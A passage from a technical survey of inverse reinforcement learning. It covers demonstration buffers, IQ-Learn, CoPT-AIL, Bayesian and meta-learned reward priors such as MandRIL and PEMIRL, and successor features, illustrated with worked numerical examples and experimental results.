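Engineers can usually place a robot in any state in a simulator, but not in the real world. Wu and colleagues give the example of a robot learning a backflip, where an engineer would have to start the robot in mid-air.

### Putting the demonstrations in the learner's memory

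Many reinforcement learning programs keep a replay buffer, a store of past transitions that they sample for training. In IRL the stored transitions carry no fixed reward. The program can label each one with its current estimate of the reward when sampling it, so old transitions remain useful after the estimate changes. Wu and colleagues start the buffer with the demonstrations, so the learner sees the expert's successful behaviour without anyone having to place the learner in the expert's states.

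The tests used four simulated robots from MuJoCo, a standard physics simulator, with 16 demonstrations each. With the demonstrations in the buffer, the learner reached 90 per cent of the expert's return after 140, 299, 207 and 165 rounds of 5,000 steps, or roughly 0.7 to 1.5 million steps. Without them, it needed 331 rounds on the second robot, so the demonstrations saved only about a tenth of the rounds there. On the first, third and fourth robots, it had still not reached that level after 200, 438 and 284 rounds.

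The buffer alone does not remove the exploration problem. In the tree, it shows the learner that the leftmost route earns a reward, but it has no data on untried routes. A learner that keeps checking whether those routes are better may still visit them all. Wu and colleagues therefore replace the inner loop's usual algorithm with offline reinforcement learning, a family of methods for learning from a fixed dataset. These methods are deliberately pessimistic, giving low Q-values to actions that the data do not cover. Since no demonstration in the tree turns right, turning right gets a very low value, and the learner goes left without exploring the rest. The learner still acts in the environment between updates and adds the results to its data, which helps it learn to recover from its own mistakes.

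Four offline algorithms were each compared, on four robots, with the ordinary algorithm using a buffer that also contained demonstrations. Pessimism reduced the number of rounds in 14 of the 16 comparisons. On the Walker robot, the ordinary algorithm needed 597 rounds and the offline algorithms between 6 and 107. Both exceptions were on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, where two offline algorithms took 150 and 180 rounds and the ordinary algorithm took 92. In a small maze, one pessimistic learner reached 97 per cent of the expert's performance, compared with 74 per cent for cloning and 21 per cent for the ordinary algorithm. Pessimism suits a learner that can act as the expert did. Wu and colleagues warn that a learner that cannot do so might have to reach the goal another way, in which case staying close to the demonstrations could be a mistake.

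### Competing only with the expert

Ren and colleagues worked out why the inner loop can stop short of the best policy for each guessed reward. Suppose that, averaged over all rounds, the learner earns nearly as much as the expert under whatever reward IRL is currently guessing. Then, for a task of H steps,

value difference ≤ average shortfall under the guessed rewards + H × average regret of the guesses.

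Regret here measures how much better a single fixed reward, chosen in hindsight, would have separated the learner from the expert. Standard methods for updating the reward drive the average regret towards zero. So if the candidate rewards include the true one, the learner cannot do much worse under it than it did under the guessed rewards. This argument does not require the learner to find the spurious leaf.

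Ren and colleagues built two algorithms on this result. HyPE trains the policy on a mixture of learner and expert transitions, adding equal amounts of each in every round so that the expert's share doesn't shrink as the learner gathers more experience. HyPER also uses the mixture to fit a model that predicts the next state. It then improves the policy inside this model, where it can restart from any expert state because the model is a program. It needs the real environment mainly to see how the current policy performs.

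The experiments compared HyPE and HyPER with five other methods on four MuJoCo robots: cloning, IQ-Learn, FILTER, standard adversarial IRL, and adversarial IRL with a penalty for departing from the expert's actions. Every method had 64 demonstrations, and the simulator sometimes executed random actions. HyPE and the other methods that learn by acting ran for a million steps, while HyPER ran for 150,000. HyPE and HyPER approached the expert's performance fastest, and their lead was larger on harder tasks. With only five demonstrations, HyPE was still the fastest of the methods without a model, but HyPER did poorly, probably because it could not fit an accurate model to so little data.

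In a large maze, FILTER and the other baselines that learn by acting earned no reward. Ren and colleagues explain that FILTER's earlier success in these mazes had also relied on mixing expert data into training. HyPE did better than these baselines but fell short of cloning until the researchers added restarts. Without restarts in the real environment, HyPER outperformed cloning, and it matched cloning with about a tenth of the interaction that HyPE with restarts needed. All the methods could use the benchmark's full stored dataset, about a million transitions for HyPER, so HyPER's low interaction count depended on a large amount of earlier data.

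The choice of method depends on what access to the environment is available. Ren and colleagues recommend FILTER where a simulator allows restarts, and HyPER where an accurate model is feasible, for instance when a household robot performs many tasks in one kitchen. HyPE requires neither, but its efficiency guarantee depends on strong assumptions about the problem.

### Reading the reward off a Q-function

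IQ-Learn takes a different approach and removes the separate inner loop. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, rearrange the first soft Bellman equation so that it gives the reward:

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)], where V is again the soft maximum of the Q-values.

Any Q-function defines both a reward and the soft-optimal policy for that reward. If an action has a Q-value of 1.2 and leads to a state with a value of 0.7, then with a discount factor of γ = 0.9 its reward is 1.2 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.57. The learner can therefore adjust the Q-function directly, without solving a new planning problem for each reward.

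To choose the Q-function, IQ-Learn maximises

E_expert[φ(Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)])] − (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)].

The first term raises the rewards of the expert's actions, and the second lowers the value of the starting states, which is what the best soft policy could earn from there. Together they favour a reward under which no policy does much better than the expert's. The function φ(x) = x − x²/(4α) penalises large rewards, and α (unrelated to FILTER's α) sets how strongly. In the bowl-of-fruit example, where there is no next state, the expression without the penalty is the log-likelihood of the agent's choices. Garg and colleagues prove that with finitely many states and actions the objective has a single maximum, which avoids the adversarial contest between a policy and a discriminator.

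With continuous actions, such as the forces in a robot's joints, the sum in V(s) becomes intractable, so IQ-Learn trains a separate policy and alternates between improving it and improving the Q-function. IQ-Learn can learn from expert transitions alone, without any interaction, or combine them with the learner's own transitions.

Garg and colleagues gave several methods a single demonstration on five simulated robots. The table shows each method's return as a percentage of the expert's.

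| Robot | IQ-Learn | Best of three earlier methods |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 100 | 94 |
| HalfCheetah | 100 | 80 |
| Walker | 97 | 78 |
| Ant | 93 | 49 |
| Humanoid | 98 | 12 |

With 20 demonstrations, IQ-Learn matched the expert at the Atari game Space Invaders and came close at Pong and Breakout. It needed about 300,000 steps, while comparable reinforcement learning methods, which use the game score, need more than a million.

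Later tests by Ren and colleagues were less favourable to IQ-Learn, which did worse than cloning on some robots and was unstable on others. They suspect the random actions in their simulator caused this, because a Q-function has to capture the environment's randomness as well as the agent's goal.

The recovered reward also mixes the goal with the environment. Adding an arbitrary number b(s) to every Q-value in state s leaves the policy unchanged, because the policy depends only on differences between actions in the same state, but it changes the reward by b(s) − γE[b(s′)]. This change, called potential shaping, does not affect the best behaviour as long as the transitions stay the same. When IQ-Learn uses expert transitions alone, only the penalty distinguishes between these versions of the reward, and it favours small rewards along the expert's path, whether or not the true rewards are small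 there. On Hopper, the recovered rewards had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones, but Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics and cannot simply be transferred to another environment.

### Pre-training the policy and the reward together

Researchers have repeatedly found that cloning the expert first and then refining the clone with adversarial imitation hardly reduces the interaction needed, because the policy deteriorates as soon as the second stage begins. In *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the reward, which starts out random and pulls the cloned policy away from the expert's.

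Their method, CoPT-AIL, obtains a starting reward from the clone itself. It sets the reward of each action to log π(a | s), the logarithm of the probability that the clone gives it. The justification again comes from the soft Bellman equations. For an expert that follows them, in a task of fixed length without discounting,

log π_E(a | s) = r(s, a) − V(s) + E[V(s′)].

The logarithm of the expert's policy is therefore the true reward after potential shaping. Over a complete run, the added values cancel except for the value of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. A policy that collects 3 more reward than another under the true reward therefore also collects 3 more under the shaped one, so the method can compare policies correctly without recovering the true reward. AIRL's f also approaches this logarithm at the end of training, so CoPT-AIL begins with an estimate of what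 AIRL has to learn through interaction.

The cloned policy drifts off course over long runs, but this harms the reward less because the reward only has to score single actions in given states. CoPT-AIL initializes both the policy and the reward from the clone, then trains both further by ordinary adversarial imitation.

With N demonstrations, K rounds of training, H steps, |S| states and |A| actions, Xu and colleagues prove that the value difference is at most of the order of

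C|S||A|H²/(KN) + √(|S||A|H⁴/(KN)) + √(|S||A|H²/N),

ignoring logarithms. The first term comes from the initial reward, the second from the policy and its training, and the third from the limited number of demonstrations. Without pre-training, the matching bound has two terms that shrink only as K grows. Here those terms also shrink with N, so good demonstrations can replace some rounds of interaction. The third term doesn't contain K at all. No amount of interaction reduces it, and halving it takes four times as many demonstrations.

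The improvement is guaranteed only if N is at least about C√(|S||A|H²/K). The constant C is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the clone visits a state to how often the expert does. If the clone often visits states that the expert almost never visits, C is large and the guarantee is weak. The proof also covers only problems with finitely many states and actions, and it assumes that the expert follows the soft equations exactly.

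Xu and colleagues tested CoPT-AIL on eight simulated control tasks, with 10 or 20 demonstrations each. They ran each method three times per task and compared the returns of the learned policies. CoPT-AIL learned at least as fast as behavioral cloning, IQ-Learn, FILTER, HyPE and two other methods, and on four of the tasks it came close to the expert with far fewer interactions. Pre-training only the policy gave about the same speed as no pre-training and was sometimes unstable, as the theory predicts.

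### Whether the reward is right

These methods mainly reduce how much the learner must interact with the environment. An observer still has to collect new demonstrations when it meets an agent with a different goal, although IQ-Learn sometimes needs only one. A learned model of the environment, such as HyPER's, could be reused for several goals, but it contains no information about which goals are likely.

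Most of the tests also measure only the final policy's performance. Wu and colleagues made the reward depend only on the state so that the environment's dynamics wouldn't shape it, but they also report returns rather than the reward's accuracy. Garg and colleagues compared rewards directly on Hopper, but in the same environment where the expert had acted.

The tree shows how a learner can get a high return by maximising a misleading reward. A clone that turns left with probability 0.99 gives a starting reward of −0.01 for each left turn and −4.6 for each right turn. A learner that maximises this reward goes left 20 times, reaches the expert's leaf and has a value difference of zero. If someone swapped the controls, so that "left" moved the learner right, the expert would press "right" to reach the same leaf, but the learner would keep pressing "left" and end up at the opposite side of the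 tree.

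## Learning a prior from demonstrations of other tasks

An observer can learn which goals are common from demonstrations of other tasks, but not from stored data on a single task. The methods in this section use demonstrations by earlier agents to estimate a prior, which is the probability of each possible goal before the new agent has done anything.

### Bayesian IRL

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) treat each action as evidence about the reward R. By Bayes' rule,

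P(R | demonstration) ∝ P(demonstration | R) × P(R).

P(R) is the prior, and the left side is the posterior, the observer's belief after watching the demonstration. The Bayesian method computes P(demonstration | R) by assuming that the agent picks action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(αQ\*(s, a)). Q\* is the ordinary action value under the best policy for R, and α measures how reliably the agent picks good actions. Maximum-entropy IRL uses soft Q-values instead and usually returns one best-fitting reward, whereas the Bayesian method assigns a probability to every reward.

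Suppose an agent has one of 100 possible goals, and each of its steps is three times as probable under its true goal as under any other. A step to the left might have a probability of 0.6 under the true goal and 0.2 under each of the other 99. Every such step triples the odds of the true goal. If its prior probability is p, its odds after n steps are

3ⁿ × p/(1 − p).

A probability of 95 per cent means odds of 19 to 1.

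| Prior probability of the true goal | Steps needed to reach 95 per cent |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (earlier agents often had this goal) | 3 |
| 0.01 (all 100 goals equally likely) | 7 |
| 0.0001 (earlier agents almost never had it) | 12 |
| 0 (the observer has ruled it out) | never |

With the uniform prior, the odds reach 729/99 ≈ 7.4 (a probability of 88 per cent) after six steps and 22 (96 per cent) after seven. A good prior saves four steps here, and a bad one adds five. A prior of zero is much worse, because zero multiplied by any amount of evidence is still zero.

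Ramachandran and Amir chose their priors by hand. They suggested a uniform prior for an observer who knows nothing, and a prior concentrated near zero for problems in which most states have little reward. In a test on computer-generated adventure games, they assumed that states differing in one detail, such as whether a door is locked, tend to have related rewards. With this prior, they recovered the rewards more accurately than with a uniform or Gaussian one, but choosing it required someone who understood the games.

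They also showed that when the posterior is uncertain, the policy with the smallest expected loss is the one that is best for the reward function averaged over the posterior. Suppose an observer of the fruit gatherer is sure that red is worth 1 and green 0, but thinks orange is equally likely to be worth 0.5 or 0.1. The average for orange is 0.3, just below the 0.33 at which going left becomes worthwhile, so the observer's own agent should go right.

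When there are too many possible rewards to list, the observer can draw samples from the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir do this with an algorithm called PolicyWalk, which wanders through the space of rewards:

1. Start with a random reward and compute its best policy.
2. Propose a small change to the reward.
3. Check whether the current policy is still the best one. If it isn't, repair it with a few rounds of policy iteration.
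4. Move to the new reward with probability 1 if its posterior is higher, and otherwise with a probability equal to the ratio of the new posterior to the old.
5. Go back to step 2, and average the rewards visited along the way.

On random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, the method came closer to the true reward than Ng and Russell's algorithm, and its policies lost less value. It still has to plan repeatedly, although the repairs in step 3 take less computation than planning from scratch. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces a sampler with much simpler steps, which scales better than PolicyWalk and also works in continuous state spaces.

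### Estimating the prior from earlier agents

The simplest learned prior is a count. Suppose an observer has watched 99 earlier agents and knows what each one wanted. Fifty had goal A, and none had goal B. The raw shares would give goal B a prior of zero, so that no later agent could ever convince the observer that it wanted B. A standard remedy is to add a small number to every count in advance. If the observer adds 0.01 for each of the 100 goals, the prior for a goal that k of n earlier agents had is

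(k + 0.01)/(n + 1).

Before the observer has seen any agents, this gives every goal a probability of 0.01. After 99 agents, it gives A a probability of 0.5 and B a probability of 0.0001. The observer then needs to see 3 steps from a new agent with goal A to be 95 per cent confident of its goal, and 12 steps from one with goal B.

The size of the added number also matters. Adding 1 for each goal instead gives A a prior of 0.26 and B a prior of 0.005, and the two agents need 4 and 8 steps. With the larger number, the prior depends less on the earlier agents and misleads less when a new agent is unusual. Choosing the number requires an assumption, made before seeing any data, about how alike agents tend to be.

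A hierarchical Bayesian model extends this reasoning to cases where the observer must also infer the earlier goals. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, start with a hyperprior, a probability distribution over priors. They assume that a prior is drawn from the hyperprior, a reward for each task is drawn from that prior, and each agent acts more or less reliably on its reward. The observer infers the prior and the rewards from all the demonstrations at once. If several earlier agents clearly valued the same few states, priors that favour those states become more probable, which affects what the observer infers about an agent whose behaviour was ambiguous.

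Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf's basic algorithm draws many candidate priors, draws a reward and a level of reliability for every task from each candidate, and weights each draw by how probable it makes the demonstrations. This becomes inefficient with long demonstrations, because few random draws fit them well. Their alternative estimates the agent's policy from the demonstration, then favours rewards under which that policy would be close to optimal. The observer only has to specify in advance how close to optimal agents tend to be, which they consider more natural than assuming an exponential rule. In their tests, the alternative was much more efficient when there was more data.

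They tested the basic model on randomly generated problems, with one 50-step demonstration per task. Learning a prior across tasks led to better policies than treating each task separately, and the advantage grew with the number of tasks. They also tried a model that assumed all the demonstrations shared one reward. Its results slowly got worse as they added tasks, because each new task added evidence about a different reward.

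### Grouping demonstrations by goal

Recordings of drivers or shoppers rarely come with labels for what each person wanted. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, sort unlabelled demonstrations into a fixed number of groups. Group j has a preference vector w_j and makes up a share ρ_j of the population. The sorting uses expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard statistical method that alternates two steps:

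1. For every demonstration, compute the probability that it belongs to each group. This is proportional to ρ_j times the probability of the recorded actions under w_j.
2. For every group, set ρ_j to the average of these probabilities. Then update w_j by running IRL on all the demonstrations, weighting each by its probability of belonging to the group.

The result is a prior over a short list of reward functions, which the observer can apply to a new agent by Bayes' rule. Suppose two groups make up 40 and 60 per cent of the population, and a new demonstration has a probability of 0.02 under the first group's reward function and 0.005 under the second's. Multiplying each probability by the group's share of the population gives 0.008 and 0.003, so the probability that the new agent belongs to the first group is 0.008/0.011, or 73 per cent. The observer can then average the two reward functions,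 weighted 73 to 27, and plan for the average, as Ramachandran and Amir recommend.

In one test, two experts crossed a small grid with puddles in the middle, one avoiding the puddles and the other ignoring them. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues gave the algorithm 12 unlabelled routes and set the number of groups to five, though there were only two experts. The algorithm found two distinct policies and three duplicates, and divided ambiguous routes between groups.

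The second test used a simulated motorway. A person drove in four styles: one avoided collisions and stayed on the road, one avoided collisions but didn't mind leaving the road, and the other two hit every car, either on the road only or anywhere. The new agent, whose reward had to be inferred, drove in the second style. Grouping the earlier drives gave better results than learning only from the new drive or pooling all the drives as if they shared one goal. The driver sought collisions in half of the pooled drives and avoided them in the other half, so no single reward could describe both.

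Grouping has the same weakness as a prior that assigns zero probability to some rewards. If none of the groups represents what a new agent wants, the method can only blend the rewards it already has.

### Building rewards from shared parts

Mendez, Shivkumar and Eaton, in *Lifelong Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), make the shared knowledge more flexible by learning parts from which to assemble rewards. They write the preference vector of task t as

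w_t = L s_t.

Each column of the matrix L is a reusable reward, and the short list s_t gives the weight of each column in task t's reward. One column might reward being near green objects and another being near yellow ones. These columns can then represent an agent that likes green and dislikes yellow, with s_t = (1, −1), even if no earlier agent had that combination of preferences. The prior on s_t favours lists that are mostly zeros, so each task should need only a few columns.

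Their algorithm, ELIRL (Efficient Lifelong IRL), handles tasks one at a time:

1. Run ordinary maximum-entropy IRL on the new task, which gives a first estimate of w_t.
2. Measure how sharply the likelihood falls as each weight moves away from this estimate.
3. Find the mostly-zero list s_t for which L s_t comes close to the estimate, allowing larger differences in weights that the demonstrations barely determine.
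4. Adjust L so that it fits the new task as well as the earlier ones.

Earlier experience helps in step 3. If the demonstrations never brought the agent near a yellow object, they provide little evidence about its weight on yellow, so the estimate relies on the shared parts. Step 4 can also improve the rewards learned for earlier tasks. When a later task changes L, those rewards change too, without any new demonstrations of the earlier tasks.

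Mendez and colleagues tested ELIRL on 100 tasks in a grid of coloured objects and on 100 simulated drivers with different preferences for lanes and speeds. After enough tasks, ELIRL learned more accurate rewards than maximum-entropy IRL alone, and policies trained on those rewards earned more true reward. Learning later tasks improved performance on most earlier ones. Performance on some of the first tasks got worse, because their lists s_t had been fitted to an early version of L. Refitting those lists reduced this decline and took almost no time.

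ELIRL took 17.1 seconds per task on the coloured grid, compared with 16.6 for maximum-entropy IRL and 1,008 for a more elaborate method that learns each task separately. ELIRL helps the observer learn more from limited demonstrations, but the inner loop takes as much computation as before because step 1 solves every new task from scratch. ELIRL also depends on hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest object of each colour.

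### Learning where to start

A robot that learns from camera images has no ready-made list of features from which to build a reward. A neural network can map images directly to rewards, but it has so many adjustable parameters that many different rewards could fit a handful of demonstrations. *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ratner and colleagues, 2019) introduces MandRIL (Meta Reward and Intention Learning), which uses earlier tasks to find starting parameters for the network from which a few steps of ordinary IRL on a few demonstrations of a new task lead to a good reward.

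Let θ be the starting parameters, and let the loss be the negative log-likelihood of a set of demonstrations under maximum-entropy IRL. Training repeats the following steps over batches of earlier tasks:

1. Split the demonstrations of each task into a training set and a test set.
2. Take an inner gradient step on the training set, φ = θ − α∇L_train(θ), which adapts the reward to this task.
3. Measure the loss of the adapted reward φ on the test set.
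4. Take an outer gradient step, which changes θ so that the test losses, added up over the tasks, would have been lower.

Plain pre-training would skip the second step and look for the one reward that best fits all the tasks. The two approaches can lead to very different starting points. Suppose the reward has a single weight w, and there are two earlier tasks with losses 0.4w² and 0.1(w − 10)², which are lowest at w = 0 and w = 10. To keep the arithmetic short, let the training and test losses be the same, with α = 1.

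| | Plain pre-training | MandRIL's objective |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 2 | 8 |
| Weight for the first task after one step | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Weight for the second task after one step | 3.6 | 8.4 |
| Total loss after the step | 4.16 | 1.28 |

Plain pre-training gives a starting point near 0 because the first task's loss is steeper. But a steeper loss also produces a larger gradient, so a single step corrects most of the error on that task from any starting point. On the second task, one step covers only a fifth of the distance to the target, so the starting point needs to be close to 10.

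The example also shows how a starting point can act as a prior. On the second task, one step takes the weight from 8 to 8.4. An observer with a Gaussian (bell-curve) prior centred on 8 and a variance of 1.25 would also pick 8.4 as the most probable weight. For parabolic losses like these, a few gradient steps from θ give the same answer as a Gaussian prior centred on θ, whose width depends on the step size, the number of steps and the curvature of the loss. Xu, Ratner and colleagues call this a coarse approximation for deep networks, where the adapted reward is unlikely to be the most probable one under any such prior. A Gaussian prior rules nothing out completely, and more steps can take the reward further from its starting point. The researchers trained with one inner step, but results on new tasks kept improving with up to 20.

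Training MandRIL takes a lot of computation. Each inner gradient requires running IRL's inner loop for the current reward. The outer gradient requires running that loop again for the adapted reward and working out how the inner gradient changes with θ. It therefore needs a known model of the environment with a manageable number of states.

#### When pre-training does harm

The first tests used SpriteWorld, a set of navigation tasks shown as overhead images. Each task places three objects from a collection of 100 on varied terrain, with one as the goal and two as obstacles. The learner saw demonstrations in one arrangement, and Xu, Ratner and colleagues measured the value difference in another, so memorising the route would not help. MandRIL did well with fewer than ten demonstrations, even when the new task contained objects not seen in training. Learning from scratch matched it at about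 20 demonstrations.

Plain pre-training on all the earlier tasks did worse than starting from random parameters, an effect called negative transfer. A likely reason is that each object is an obstacle twice as often as it is a goal. A reward averaged over all the tasks would therefore discourage the learner from approaching any object, including the new goal, and the learner would first have to unlearn this from the few demonstrations.

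A second set of tests used simulated houses, with 1,004 tasks for training and five demonstrations of each new task. The agent had to either reach an object or room, or pick up an object and carry it somewhere. The table shows the success rate of an agent that planned with the learned reward.

| Method | Carrying, familiar houses | Reaching, familiar houses | Carrying, new houses | Reaching, new houses |
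|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.4% | 8.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |
| IRL after plain pre-training | 37.3% | 83.7% | 38.3% | 89.7% |
| IRL from scratch | 42.4% | 87.9% | 48.1% | 89.9% |
| MandRIL | 52.3% | 90.7% | 56.3% | 91.0% |

Over all new tasks in familiar houses, Xu, Ratner and colleagues report success rates of 77.3 per cent for MandRIL, 65.4 per cent for training from scratch and 60.8 per cent after plain pre-training. MandRIL's total doesn't match its results on the two kinds of task, which give about 72 per cent when weighted like the other rows, but the methods rank in the same order with either figure. Plain pre-training did worse than training from scratch on both kinds of task, while MandRIL helped most with carrying, where there was more room to improve.

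IRL from scratch was a strong baseline partly because it had access to every view in the house, more than 2,000 images on average, which helped it learn useful visual features. MandRIL still needed demonstrations, since it succeeded on only 20.7 per cent of the tasks in familiar houses before adapting to the five it received.

### Inferring the task from one demonstration

MandRIL requires exact planning and demonstrations grouped by task. PEMIRL (Probabilistic Embeddings for Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning), introduced by Yu and colleagues in 2019, removes both requirements. It describes each task by a latent variable m, a short list of unobserved numbers. In a navigation problem, m might come to encode the position of the target.

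PEMIRL trains three networks together. The first, q(m | τ), estimates the task variable m from a demonstration τ. The second, f(s, a, m), gives the reward for that task, and the third, π(a | s, m), is a policy for it. PEMIRL trains the reward and policy adversarially, as in AIRL, but with m as an extra input.

On its own, this arrangement has an easy way to fail. The networks could ignore m and settle on one average reward for all the demonstrations. Yu and colleagues prevent this by also maximising the mutual information between m and the behaviour that the reward produces,

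I(m; τ) = E[log p(m | τ) − log p(m)].

Mutual information measures how much a run of behaviour reveals about m. Suppose there are two equally likely tasks, walking forwards and walking backwards. If the reward does not depend on m, the agent walks the same way in both, so the probability an observer assigns to the correct task stays at 0.5 and the mutual information is log 0.5 − log 0.5 = 0. If the two rewards produce clearly different walks, that probability rises to 1 and the mutual information is log 1 − log 0.5 ≈ 0.69, the largest value possible with two tasks.

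The true p(m | τ) is too hard to compute, so the inference network stands in for it. Training repeats these steps:

1. Estimate m for a batch of demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act with each m held fixed.
3. Adjust the inference network and the reward so that the network can recover m from the policy's runs.
4. Adjust the reward so that it separates the demonstrations from the policy's runs, as in AIRL.
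5. Improve the policy on the new reward.

For a new task, the observer feeds a single demonstration into the inference network to get m, then inserts m into the reward. In a maze test, leaving out the mutual-information term worsened the return from −14.1 to −39.2.

Yu and colleagues tested PEMIRL on four simulated control problems: steering a point through a maze, making the robot ant walk in a given direction, and using robot arms to sweep an object or push a mug to a target. With one demonstration of each test task, PEMIRL's policy did about as well as the best imitation methods that also used a task variable, and was clearly better only at sweeping. Ordinary AIRL, trained on all the demonstrations without a task variable, did much worse on all four problems.

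The inferred reward was useful when the environment changed. After showing the demonstration, the researchers either moved the barrier in the maze to the other side or disabled two of the ant's legs, then trained a new policy on the inferred reward. The table gives the returns under the true reward.

| | Maze with moved barrier | Ant with disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-imitation policy, used directly | −28.6 | −27.9 |
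| New policy trained on AIRL's reward | −29.1 | −76.2 |
| New policy trained on PEMIRL's reward | −9.0 | 152.6 |
| Expert | −5.4 | 331.2 |

The copied policies kept steering towards the side where the gap used to be. A new policy trained on PEMIRL's reward went round the barrier, and the disabled ant learned to turn and walk on its two healthy legs, although it earned less than half of the expert's return.

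One demonstration was enough to infer the goal, but training the new policies took 5.4 million simulated steps in the maze and 18 million for the ant, slightly more than training on the true reward. Learning the prior took another 32 million steps for the maze and 13.8 million for the ant. The maze and robot-arm experiments each used 100 training tasks. The ant had just two tasks, forwards and backwards, so its demonstration only had to show which of two familiar goals applied.

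### Learning without the other environments

PEMIRL practises in the environments of all the training tasks. That is easy in a simulator, but a company with old recordings of robots cleaning many rooms may be unable to rebuild the rooms. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalize and Guide*, address this case. They compare what several settings assume the learner has:

| Setting | Demonstrations of the new task | Demonstrations of other tasks | Practice on the new task | Practice on the other tasks |
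|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional IRL | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Few-shot imitation | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Meta-IRL | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Few-shot IRL with multi-task demonstrations | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Their method for the last setting, MPG (Multitask discriminator Proximity-Guided IRL), adds two rewards together:

reward = d(s, a) + λ[p(s) − p(s′)],

where s′ is the next state.

The first part, d, is a classifier that takes a demonstration and a state-action pair, and estimates whether an expert at the demonstrated task would have produced the pair. Liu and Zhang train it on the demonstrations of all the tasks. A pair counts as a match if it comes from the same task as the demonstration, and as a mismatch if it comes from a different task or from the learner's own actions. The classifier can thus learn from many tasks how to tell whether an action fits a demonstration, and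 apply this to a task with only a few demonstrations.

A classifier gives little guidance to a learner that has dropped a block and is far from anything an expert did. The second part, p, estimates how many steps separate a state from the nearest expert state. Training sets p to zero at expert states and pushes it up everywhere else the learner has been, but p can fall by at most ζ in one step. As a result, p at any state can't exceed ζ times the number of steps in the shortest known route back to an expert state. Liu and Zhang set ζ = 0.001 and λ = 100, so each step towards the expert's states earns about 0.1. Going in a circle earns nothing from this part because the gains and losses cancel.

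They tested MPG on a maze, on block stacking and on seven tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer or unlocking a door. The learner received between 2 and 25 demonstrations of the new task and 200 of each related task. Starting positions varied from run to run, as did the positions of objects in most tasks. MPG succeeded 81.2 per cent of the time on average, 24.7 percentage points more than the average obtained by picking the best of nine other methods for each task. It came first on eight of the nine tasks and a close second in the maze.

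Some of these leads are uncertain. On the door-locking task, MPG scored 57.6 per cent with a margin of error of about 32 points, while the best alternative scored 52.0. PEMIRL averaged only 11.0 per cent, but it had to split a fixed training budget among all the tasks, while MPG used its whole budget on one. That comparison favours MPG for a learner with a single new task, but a learner who expects many could spread PEMIRL's training over all of them.

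Both parts of the reward contributed, and removing the other tasks' demonstrations made the results worse. On block stacking, performance improved when the number of related tasks rose from two to four, but it levelled off at eight.

MPG's reward describes what the agent wants less well than PEMIRL's does. It is learned alongside one particular policy, and Liu and Zhang acknowledge that it cannot be used to train a new policy from scratch. MPG therefore shows that old demonstrations can help a learner acquire a skill, but an observer could not reuse its reward for a robot with different legs or a maze with a different barrier.

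### Who supplies the demonstrations

Learning a prior can take far more demonstrations of other tasks than it saves on new ones. For each robot-arm task, MPG used 2,000 demonstrations of ten related tasks. If a prior built from that many saved 15 demonstrations on each new task, it would have to be applied to 134 new tasks before it saved more demonstrations than it used. The approach is much easier to justify when the recordings already exist, as they might for drivers or warehouse robots.

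In the experiments, the demonstrations took little human effort because computers produced most of them. Yu and colleagues trained their experts on the true rewards, and Liu and Zhang used planners and hand-written controllers. When people have to demonstrate every task, they must choose a varied set of related tasks and perform each one well, which BASIS doesn't require.

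## Successor features: separating the environment from the goal

Agents in the same environment may have different goals, but the same action has the same immediate consequences for all of them. An observer who already knows what actions lead to could reuse that knowledge for every new agent and infer only the goal. Successor features make this possible by separating what an agent can expect to encounter after an action from how much it values each thing it encounters.

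### From rewards to action values

As in maximum-entropy IRL, let the reward be a weighted sum of features, r(s, a) = w · φ(s, a). The action value under a policy π is then

Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

= E[w · φ₀ + γ w · φ₁ + γ² w · φ₂ + …]

= w · E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …]

= w · ψ(s, a).

The weights can move outside the expectation because the agent's goal stays the same from step to step. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) named ψ(s, a) the successor features of the action. They are the same discounted sum as Abbeel and Ng's feature totals, but start from a particular state and action instead of the beginning of the task.

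Successor features satisfy their own Bellman equation,

ψ(s, a) = φ(s, a) + γE[ψ(s′, a′)],

where the policy π chooses the next action a′. Each feature plays the part of a reward, so any standard method for learning the action values of a policy can also learn ψ.

The idea goes back to Peter Dayan's 1993 successor representation, which has one feature per state and predicts the discounted number of times the agent will visit that state. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) places it between two older approaches. A full model of the environment can be used to predict almost anything about the future, but only with a lot of computation. Stored action values can be looked up immediately, but a change in one reward can make many of them wrong. The successor representation stores the long-run consequences of a policy without the rewards, so when the rewards change,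 computing the policy's new values requires only a new weighted sum.

The fruit grid has 200 states, so Dayan's version needs 200 × 200 = 40,000 numbers for each policy. Successor features with one entry per fruit colour need 200 × 4 × 3 = 2,400. Evaluating the policy for a new goal then takes 2,400 multiplications, whereas planning from scratch for the same goal took about 10 million operations.

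### One corridor, two goals

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with a red fruit three steps to its left and a green fruit two steps to its right. It chooses a direction and walks that way until it picks a fruit, which ends the run. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9. If the agent goes left, it reaches the red fruit on the third step, so ψ_red = 0.9² = 0.81. If it goes right, it reaches the green fruit on the second step, so ψ_green = 0.9.

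| First step | ψ_red | ψ_green | Q if red is worth 1 and green 0.5 | Q if red is worth 0.5 and green 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.405 |
| Right | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.9 |

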